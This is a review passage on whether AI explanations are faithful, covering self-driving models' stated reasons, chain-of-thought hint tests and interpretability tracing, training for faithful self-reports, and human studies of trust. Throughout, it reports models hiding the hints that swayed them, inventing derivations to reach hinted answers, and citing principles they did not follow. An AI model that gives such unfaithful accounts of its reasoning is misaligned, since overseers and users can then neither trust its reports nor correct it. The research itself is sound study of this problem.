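Taken literally, the condition that the text alone determines the car's actions is too strict for driving. The words "keep lane" don't specify how sharply the lane bends or how far away the lorry is, so a car that met the condition would steer without using the images. A more sensible requirement is that the text should determine which manoeuvre the car carries out and the images should determine the details.

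Testing even this weaker requirement means changing the text and the scene separately. The table shows what the car behind the lorry would do under three accounts of how it uses the text and the scene.

| Images | Text | Only the text decides | Only the images decide | Either warning is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | "A van is approaching" | stay | stay | stay |
| Van | "The lane is clear" | change lanes | stay | stay |
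| No van | "A van is approaching" | stay | change lanes | stay |
| No van | "The lane is clear" | change lanes | change lanes | change lanes |

Editing only the text gives the second row, where a car that responds to either warning behaves the same as one that ignores the text. Erasing the van and letting the model write a new reason will usually give the fourth row, where all three cars change lanes. Only the third row would show whether a car responds to either warning or ignores the text, and it requires the engineer to erase the van but keep the old sentence. A car that stays in its lane in all four rows does so for some other reason, such as an upcoming exit.

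Editing text is hard to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues use consistency as a substitute. They check whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. They prove that all five checks will pass if the text mediates the action and the judge of consistency is perfect.

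They point out that the converse is false. A car that stays in its lane because of its exit can cite a van instead and, if the van exists, still pass all five checks. The proof also assumes that each step follows from the meaning of the one before. A model that turned left whenever it wrote "turn right" would depend entirely on its text and still fail the check. Alpamayo-1.5 may be a milder case, if its text influences its path but doesn't match it well.

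### Training for consistency

To turn the five checks into a reward, the team trained a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates how likely a pair is to be consistent. It learned from labels produced by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human judges on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the pair. Pinocchio matched Gemini's labels 87 per cent of the time.

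The team then trained a driving model with the reward

−(path error) + the sum of log c over the five pairs,

where c is Pinocchio's probability, along with a reward for using the right format. A pair that Pinocchio considers 90 per cent likely to be consistent costs the model about 0.1, and one it considers 10 per cent likely costs 2.3. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

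| Training | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching reference reasons | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward for the path and from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

With Pinocchio, all five pairs were consistent 18 percentage points more often than with the path reward alone. The path error was about 4 per cent higher by these figures, though the paper reports about 5 per cent. The model rewarded for matching reference reasons described the scene more accurately, but its paths matched what it said less closely. Since Gemini supplied Pinocchio's training labels and judged the results, some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences.

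The team also tried a reward based on swapping in other reasons, which is closer to testing whether the text matters. All five pairs were then consistent in 43.9 per cent of cases, hardly more than with the path reward alone.

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare emergencies. They used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, then counted how often a model both recognised the hazard and changed its path because of it. The model trained with Pinocchio did both in 7.6 per cent of cases and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6 per cent. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is therefore a difference between about five scenes and three. The models changed their paths appropriately more often, in 31.8 per cent of cases for the model trained with Pinocchio and 15.4 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. In most of those cases, then, Gemini did not find that the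 stated reason and the new path both responded to the hazard and were consistent with each other.

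## How well language models account for their own answers

When a language model answers a question, the question, the answer and the reason are all text. Anyone can change a sentence of the question, ask again and see whether the answer changes. This makes it easy to find out what an answer depended on and compare that with the reason the model gave. Checking a driving model's reason against its decision takes more care, because the reason is in words and the decision is a path.

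Some models write out their working step by step before they answer. This *chain of thought* can influence the answer because it comes first. Other explanations are post hoc, written when someone asks why the model gave its answer. Either kind can be unfaithful to how the model reached the answer.

### Hints that went unmentioned

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a few solved examples in which they had reordered the options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question even when it was wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks and that the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. Instead,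 the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, did somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions, such as a statement that the answer is C. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. The hint was certainly one cause of these answers, so a chain of thought that omits it and argues for C from the facts looks very much like a rationalisation.

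Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put misleading hints into questions for 11 models, which mentioned the hints in only 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials. This low figure is limited evidence about the models' explanations because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect and the model had no reason to mention it. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models said they had 99.4 per cent of the time. Mehta concludes that they had chosen not to report it, but the question was leading, and the models could still read the hint when they answered.

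Mehta also instructed the models to look for hints and report them. They then did so every time a hint was present, but their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and they also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of questions that had none. Mehta detected these reports by searching for words such as "hint", so some of the false alarms may have been sentences like "I see no hints". Even when the reports are accurate, listing every hint does not show which ones changed the model's answer.

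### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can identify one cause of a model's answer from the outside by planting a hint. In 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey instead looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which internal features contributed to its answers. Barez and colleagues describe two of these cases.

In one tracing experiment, a language model added 36 and 59. When someone asked how it had reached its answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the 1 to 3 and 5, which gives 95. But the tracing found features that work like entries in a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that calculate. The model's description left out the lookup.

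The model probably learned to add and to describe addition separately. It could have learned the description from people's accounts of how they add, and the adding from practice at predicting the right numbers. Such training doesn't reward a description for matching the model's own calculation. The network that wrote reasons for a frog's moves had the same problem, although there the moves and the reasons came from different systems.

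The other case was a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and so reached 4. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and invented the 0.8 because it leads to 4. This is worse than the addition case, where the schoolbook method is at least a sound way to get 95.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

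Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought doesn't explain a model's answer unless someone has checked it. They require that each step affect the answer, that the answer depend on the stated reasoning rather than on something else, and that the text include every critical cause. They also ask for correct reasoning, but accept that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully. By their estimate, 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought relied on the text accurately describing the model's reasoning, as did 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems.

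In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to an earlier version of this argument, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A few sentences can't record everything that happened in a network, and the hint may be part of what they leave out.

Researchers first ran the usual hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then tested those chains in other ways. Replacing the whole text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. They also trained the model to forget a single reasoning step. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

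Zaman and Srivastava also asked the same questions repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90 per cent of questions. The other two stayed below 50 per cent, and repetition hardly helped when the hint was in the formatting. Users normally read only one attempt, so they could see the hint mentioned much less often than the 90 per cent figure suggests. A model that mentions a hint in one attempt out of ten will mention it at least once in 16 attempts 81 per cent of the time.

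A hint can influence a language model's answer through the text the model writes, even if that text never mentions the hint. A hint in favour of C may lead the model to write down facts that favour C, and those facts may then lead it to answer C. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this, so it would be wrong to assume that such text has no effect on the answer. But text can influence an answer without explaining it. For example, if a car writes about a van whenever it sees an exit sign, the text may affect what the car does without revealing that the sign prompted it.

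Suppose a model answers C after being given a hint, but would have answered B without it. Its chain of thought cites facts in favour of C and leaves out the hint. Those facts were there either way, so they can't explain why the model answered C rather than B, but the hint can. The same chain of thought might correctly explain why the model answered C rather than D. Whether it is merely incomplete therefore depends on which alternative answer the reader has in mind.

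In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and like Barez and colleagues, they want researchers to check chains of thought by several methods.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

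Newer models follow planted hints less often, so hint tests find fewer failures even if the explanations have not improved. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measured simulatability by having a predictor guess how a model would answer a related question, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

Suppose a model reads about a 65-year-old whose chest hurts during exercise and whose cholesterol is normal. It answers "heart disease" and explains that the pain comes on with exercise. The predictor then considers five similar patients:

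| Patient | Model's answer | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, pain, normal cholesterol | disease | disease (right) | disease (right) |
| 65, pain, high cholesterol | disease | disease (right) | disease (right) |
| 65, no pain, normal cholesterol | healthy | disease (wrong) | healthy (right) |
| 45, no pain, normal cholesterol | healthy | disease (wrong) | healthy (right) |
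| 65, no pain, high cholesterol | disease | disease (right) | healthy (wrong) |

Accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, a *simulatability gain* of 20 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Here that is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50 per cent. The explanation is incomplete but still useful. It corrected two predictions and spoiled one, because it left out the fact that high cholesterol also counts.

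Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The second case in each pair was usually a real record that differed from the first in at most two details. Five language models predicted the tested models' answers, and explanations made these predictions more accurate for every tested model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, after subtracting the correct predictions they made wrong.

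Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, since a model may not always give the same answer to the same question. But a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma-3-27B. With the explanations, the predictors achieved only about 35 per cent for each.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle. The pedestrians' sex evidently affected its choice. Explanations were least useful on such moral dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for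 diagnosing diabetes.

Self-knowledge also accounts for only a small part of the average gains. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models, and by even less for the other families. Most of the gain therefore comes from a sensible account of why a model might give that answer, which will often be true because different models seem to judge these cases in similar ways. Such an account is least reliable when a model has an unusual reason, which is when a user most needs a faithful explanation.

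### Why other measures disagree

Two studies from 2026 are less encouraging, but they measured different things. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested four models' reports about their own state while they tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the models rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and resetting them to a neutral state, although it had no effect on the task.

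After the models used the tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A neutral tool had a much smaller effect, and the soothing description alone was enough to lower the ratings, so they don't track progress on the task. Szeider points out that the ratings could still be faithful if the description changed some internal state that the model then reported correctly. Either way, the experiment wasn't about why a model gave an answer, so it doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues.

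In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it answered directly with its activity when it answered after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in each case. Erasing the shared features made the direct answer much less likely, while erasing the same number of other features had almost no effect, so the shared features often drove the answer. But a large overlap did not reliably mean a large effect, and some influential concepts never appeared in the written reasoning.

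That is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. The team studied only questions on which both methods gave the same answer, and measured activity at the point where the model gives that answer. Some of the shared features may represent the answer itself. Erasing them would then make the answer less likely even if the model had chosen it first and fitted the reasoning to it.

An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a model bases its diagnosis on exercise pain for 95 patients in 100 and follows a doctor's suggestion in the notes for the other five, but its explanation always cites exercise pain. The explanation would do well on simulatability across ordinary patients, because it correctly reports the usual cause. It would score zero on a hint test, which looks only at cases where the suggestion changed the answer. Replacing the explanation with dots might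 not change the diagnosis, because the model can still read about the pain in the notes. The explanation would then fail that test in all 100 cases.

Chance can also distort the results. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma or asking the same question twice can change a model's answer. A single changed answer is therefore poor evidence that the edited words were a cause. Repeating each question many times, before and after the edit, largely solves this problem.

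### Training models to give better accounts

If editing a question shows whether a detail affected a model's answer, developers can reward the model for reporting that correctly. Hase and Potts did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (February 2026). They added cues to questions, such as a professor's opinion, and recorded each model's answers with and without them. A second model read the chain of thought and tried to predict the answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain of thought to state the cue's influence. Training then favoured chains of thought that allowed correct predictions and discouraged those that didn't, but it did not discourage models from following the cues.

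Hase and Potts scored the result of the training by combining how often a reader of the text recognised that a cue had changed the answer with how often the reader recognised that it hadn't. This score rose by 35 points, but predictions improved by only 2 points with more varied changes to the question, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". The training also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an option instead of for one. The models had apparently learned to report one kind of influence, but little about explaining answers in general.

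In July 2026, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used a simpler reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question. The model earned a point if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or didn't mention one that hadn't. For example, a model might answer that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report because Jordan wanted to help. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting the credit, the explanation should mention the secrecy.

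Before training, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its appearance in the explanation was close to zero. With training, it rose to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on sets of questions that the models hadn't trained on. Transfer to the other kind of insertion was weak. One model that had trained on inserted words improved somewhat at reporting users' opinions, but the reverse didn't happen, and a second model showed no such transfer.

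Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at recognising these influences when asked about them, but still failed to mention them when explaining their answers.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with mistakes that models make in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short program and, in 26 of 30 attempts, misstated the range of numbers returned by a function with parameters called "max" and "min". When an automated investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts, which showed that the names had misled the model. The team collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour.

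These predictions improved on new cases, on conversations from a different source and on planted hints, which the training had not included. This transfer was much broader than in the other studies. Training the models to give explanations in their own words worked less well. A large model improved from 59 to 68 per cent at attributing its answers to hints, but a small one did not. On other cases, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

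### Whether a model knows its own causes best

People have what philosophers call *privileged access* to some of their own states. For example, they can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. A language model with something similar could explain its answers using facts about its own workings that nobody could learn from the answers themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models have such access, because a model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, with no separate record of how it reached the answer.

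Some apparent self-knowledge requires no special access to the model's own workings. For example, after writing a sentence, a language model can sometimes report its own *temperature*, the setting for how randomly it chooses words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a follow-up in which a different model read the same sentence and guessed the temperature just as well. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting.

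Comparing a model's explanations of itself with another model's is fairer when both get the same training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to predict what its original version would answer if a hint were removed. The trained model was exactly right in 83 per cent of cases, up from 9 per cent before training. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training to predict Qwen's answers, was right in 58 per cent. Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting the effects of altering Qwen's internal activity, scoring 64 per cent to Llama's 54 per cent.

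Part of this advantage may come from similarity. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe the internal features of one Llama model, one closely related model did as well as the model itself and another did slightly worse. Both did better on most measures than a version almost nine times their size. A model built and trained in much the same way seems to have the same "access", so that word may be too strong.

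In other tests the advantage is small or absent. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations beat those of outsiders by only 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, then repeated this with data about the other. Both times, the outsider predicted the model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. They studied behaviour from ordinary use, which is closer than planted hints to what a user might ask about.

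*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an explanation can draw on the workings behind an answer. The researchers trained a model on explanations of its own earlier behaviour, while a second part of the training kept its behaviour close to the original. The behaviour still shifted a little, so some of the training explanations went out of date. The training included no explanations of the new behaviour. Yet where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for planted hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals of requests.

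The team then copied internal activity from one question to another, much like the swaps that test what a network's numbers represent. The copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. When the team left out the part of the training that held behaviour steady, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations no longer kept up with the behaviour. So a model's explanation can come from some of the same internal workings as its answer, depending on how developers train the model. The result covers only questions about whether removing one given detail would change the answer.

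Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires a model to represent its own states as such, and they find that current evidence doesn't establish that models do this. But an explanation can be faithful without any self-knowledge, just as a speedometer's reading can be accurate.

Editing the question and seeing whether the answer changes is usually better evidence of why a model gave an answer than the model's own account. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' program costs one or two dollars. Explanations would be most valuable, but are also hardest to check, when no simple edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test.

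## What people understand and do after hearing an explanation

A faithful explanation can still leave people unable to predict what the system will do, or trusting it too much. Suppose a self-driving car stays behind a lorry because of a van, and the display gives that reason. The passenger may like the explanation but not know whether the car would also wait for a motorcycle. Or she may understand it and still trust the car too much, for example in fog, when its cameras might miss the van. Researchers therefore need to measure preference, understanding and reliance separately, and experiments show that an explanation can improve one without improving the others.

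### Which explanations people prefer

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to watch short animations of a car in traffic and explain what it did. There were 14 scenarios, such as a car that brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a lorry. Apart from a plain description, the researchers asked for three kinds of answer:

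- **Purpose:** why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal.
- **Mechanism:** how the situation influenced the car.
- **Counterfactual:** what changes to the scene would have made the car act differently.

Another 382 people rated the 986 explanations from 1 to 5 for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. The answers and ratings make up a data set called HEADD, short for Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions.

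Explanations of purpose and of mechanism both scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones, with regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10. In one scenario, a car stops for pedestrians at a crossing. The explanation that it stopped to obey the law and keep them safe averaged 4.8, while the explanation that it would have sped up if they hadn't been there averaged 4.33.

Asking for a purpose had no advantage over asking for a mechanism. But writers often gave both, so the raters also judged how far each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. These ratings predicted quality better than any other feature the team measured, including the number of causes, whichever question the writer had answered. Whether the writers believed that a person or a computer was driving made no difference. The kind of question had even less effect on trust, with coefficients of 0.04.

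In an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, participants saw a program decide whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. They found counterfactual explanations, such as "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit", more satisfying than causal ones, such as "drinking 5 units caused the person to be above the limit". Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that this preference depends on the program being so simple. People see a self-driving car as an agent with goals, but the counterfactual question prompted answers about what the car's choice depended on, such as whether pedestrians were crossing, rather than the goal behind it.

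This account is reasonable, but the study's design may also have contributed to the result. The counterfactual question asked people to invent changes to the scene, while the others asked them to explain what had happened. Unlike the writers, the raters didn't know where the car was heading, so explanations that mentioned its destination gave them new information. The researchers had also made the animations themselves, so the ratings could reflect only how well an explanation fitted the scene, not how well it matched the way a planner had reached its decision.

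CEMA is a program that explains a real planner's decisions by simulating alternatives. In the CEMA paper, Gyevnar and colleagues had 200 people rate its explanations and the best-rated human-written explanations of the same scenes. CEMA's explanations scored at least as well as the human ones, and significantly better when nothing identified them as CEMA's. Half the participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before reading any explanations, and half afterwards. Trust was slightly higher in the second group, by 0.11 points.

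The group that reported more trust had read both CEMA's explanations and the human ones, so the extra trust can't be attributed to CEMA alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also reported more trust, but they may have trusted self-driving cars to begin with. The study didn't test whether anyone could predict the car's behavior better, or whether the car deserved the extra trust.

### Whether explanations help people predict a system

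Mayne and colleagues use a test called *counterfactual simulation*, in which the explanation of one answer has to help predict another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes it from *forward simulation*, in which a person sees a case and its explanation and predicts the system's decision in that same case.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation to test how much faithfulness matters to the listener. They simulated an AI that sorted graphs into two classes according to one region of each graph, and 200 people tried to predict its decisions from highlighting on the graphs. The highlighting overlapped with the region the AI used by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Each person did 20 practice rounds with feedback, then made 20 predictions without feedback.

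People predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70 or 55 per cent accurate than when it was 100 per cent accurate. They did no worse at 55 than at 70, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Poorer highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect highlighting, only some people did much better than chance. A faithful explanation can therefore fail to help many people, and a slightly inaccurate one may do little harm.

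Some people who made accurate predictions described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, much as the Pong networks returned the ball by tracking the wrong paddle. People's ratings were an even poorer guide to their understanding, because they correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. People given faulty explanations couldn't tell how well they had understood.

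Results with language models are more encouraging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked them to predict its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they could also read GPT-4's explanations. However, Mayne and colleagues found that a sensible explanation from a different model can help automated predictors almost as much, so the gain need not come from a model's knowledge of itself.

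An accurate explanation of an AI system can also mislead people about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Some people also read explanations, for example that the AI would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

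People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend buying the plant than people who saw only the prediction, though they didn't think plants predicted salary any better than the other group did. They had mistaken a correlation in the model for a cause. The effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. In that experiment, a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, which needn't be causes, reduced people's willingness to recommend the plant to about the level of those who had seen no explanation.

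A passenger could make a similar mistake. Suppose the car rejects any lane change when a vehicle is less than 30 metres behind, and its explanation is, "If the van had been 40 metres back, I would have changed lanes." This correctly describes the car's behaviour, but if she concludes that 40 metres is a safe gap, she may pull out in front of a van gaining on her at 12 metres per second, which would close 48 metres during a four-second lane change.

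### Empty explanations

An explanation can be empty as well as wrong. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people would put up with a small inconvenience for someone who gave a reason with no real content. Researchers call such reasons *placebic*, after placebos. According to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), placebic reasons stopped working when more was at stake, while real ones still had an effect. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations increased trust in a program that recommended healthy choices, just as real ones did.

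In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people learn from explanations. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for various imaginary people to claim a state pension. After each practice question, one group read a real explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third saw only the right answer. Everyone then took a test without help.

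People's average error in the test was 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Real explanations clearly worked better than empty ones, which were no better than no explanation. Compared with no explanation, real ones significantly increased the bonuses people earned for accuracy, but the difference in average error could be due to chance.

The study showed that people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying on only one of three scales, satisfaction with the program, although the abstract states the result without that limit. On the other two scales, the study established neither a difference nor equivalence. Satisfaction with the program was also unrelated to test results, so a survey about the program would not have shown which explanations taught people something.

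### When people follow wrong advice

Someone relies on a system appropriately if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Explanations often help people only to follow right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed right advice from an AI 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations and 69.9 per cent without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

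People are somewhat selective about which AI answers they accept. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had already given an answer switched to the AI's answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. Following wrong advice that often would be dangerous in a car.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. School leavers, in five groups of 25, each judged whether eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were right. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants accepted right and wrong answers, and how often they said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The gap between the two acceptance rates measures how well they told right answers from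 wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap | Found helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | not asked |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |

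In a study by Palod and colleagues, the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong answers was just as large when they saw the full reasoning as when they saw arguments for and against the answer. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest when people saw arguments on both sides, but it fell only from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent, or by about seven judgements in 100.

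The last column shows that people found the arguments for the answers most helpful for understanding how DeepSeek-R1 had reached them. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote those arguments, so they could match how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers only by luck. People found DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, which could at least have influenced its answers, the least helpful.

Explanations seem to help people more when they can be checked. Palod and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations contained inconsistencies. Palod and colleagues also cite work by Bo and colleagues in which several measures reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, perhaps because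 the measures also made people more sceptical of good advice.

Forcing people to think before they accept an answer can also help, but they may not like it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends making users ask why a recommendation might be wrong. It cites an experiment in which the conditions people liked and trusted least were the ones where they did best when the AI was wrong.

Suppose a self-driving car says it stayed in its lane because of a van. The car might make this explanation checkable by showing the van on a screen with its distance and speed. The passenger could then confirm that the van was there and posed a danger, but not that it was why the car stayed in its lane. If the car was actually waiting for its exit, the picture would make the false explanation more convincing.

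### When a car gives the wrong reason

In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues tested deliberately wrong explanations on 232 people, mostly young, who watched videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw the same drive with three explanations. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and the third also gave the wrong action, "Merging right". The ratings in the table are out of 10.

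| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on it rather than take over | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell, since the car drove identically each time. But the drop may have been sensible. If the explanation is faithful, a car that reports a pedestrian as a cyclist has misidentified the pedestrian, and its next mistake might affect its driving.

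The viewers could see these errors, and seeing all three versions made the errors easier to notice. The study therefore shows how people react to implausible explanations. A passenger who can see a van would find "risk of collision" plausible, even if the real reason was the exit. The participants also only said what they would do, and none had to decide whether to take over a moving car.

Other evidence on wrong explanations is mixed. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), unfaithful explanations reduced trust in a system of middling accuracy. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive explanations can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. The difference may depend on whether people can spot the error.

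### How to tell whether someone has understood

Ratings of satisfaction, helpfulness or trust measure how plausible an explanation seems, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. They still matter, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. A listener's ability to predict what the system will do is better evidence of correct understanding, provided the test includes cases where a plausible but false explanation would lead to a wrong prediction.

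Suppose the car stays in its lane only because its exit is coming up, and researchers test passengers on 20 scenes near the exit, 18 of them with a van close behind in the left lane. A passenger who believes the car is avoiding collisions will predict 18 decisions correctly, while one who knows about the exit will predict all 20. A small study could easily miss that difference. If the left lane were empty in ten scenes instead of two, the scores would be 10 and 20.

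Researchers also need a comparison like Mayne and colleagues', with another group reading a plausible explanation from someone who knows nothing about the planner. Asking people to describe the car's rule in their own words can identify those who predict well for the wrong reason, as some of Baer's participants did.

Jacovi and colleagues add that explanation is usually a process. When the system does something that contradicts a listener's understanding of it, the listener can ask again and correct that understanding. A single test right after one explanation may therefore underestimate how much people would learn from a car that answers follow-up questions.

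Researchers should test reliance separately, using some decisions they know to be wrong. They should report how often people accept right decisions and how often they accept wrong ones, because an explanation that makes people accept everything will look good whenever the system is usually right. For drivers, the most relevant measure is whether they take over when the car is about to make a mistake and leave it alone otherwise.

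### Language models as judges

Many evaluations use a language model instead of people to judge explanations, and the same distinctions apply. If the model sees only the scene and the explanation, its rating measures how plausible the explanation is to a language model. If it compares the explanation with an expert's, the result measures agreement with the expert. Agreement is good evidence of faithfulness only if the expert knows how the system decided, as IGP2's designers did when they explained its choices.

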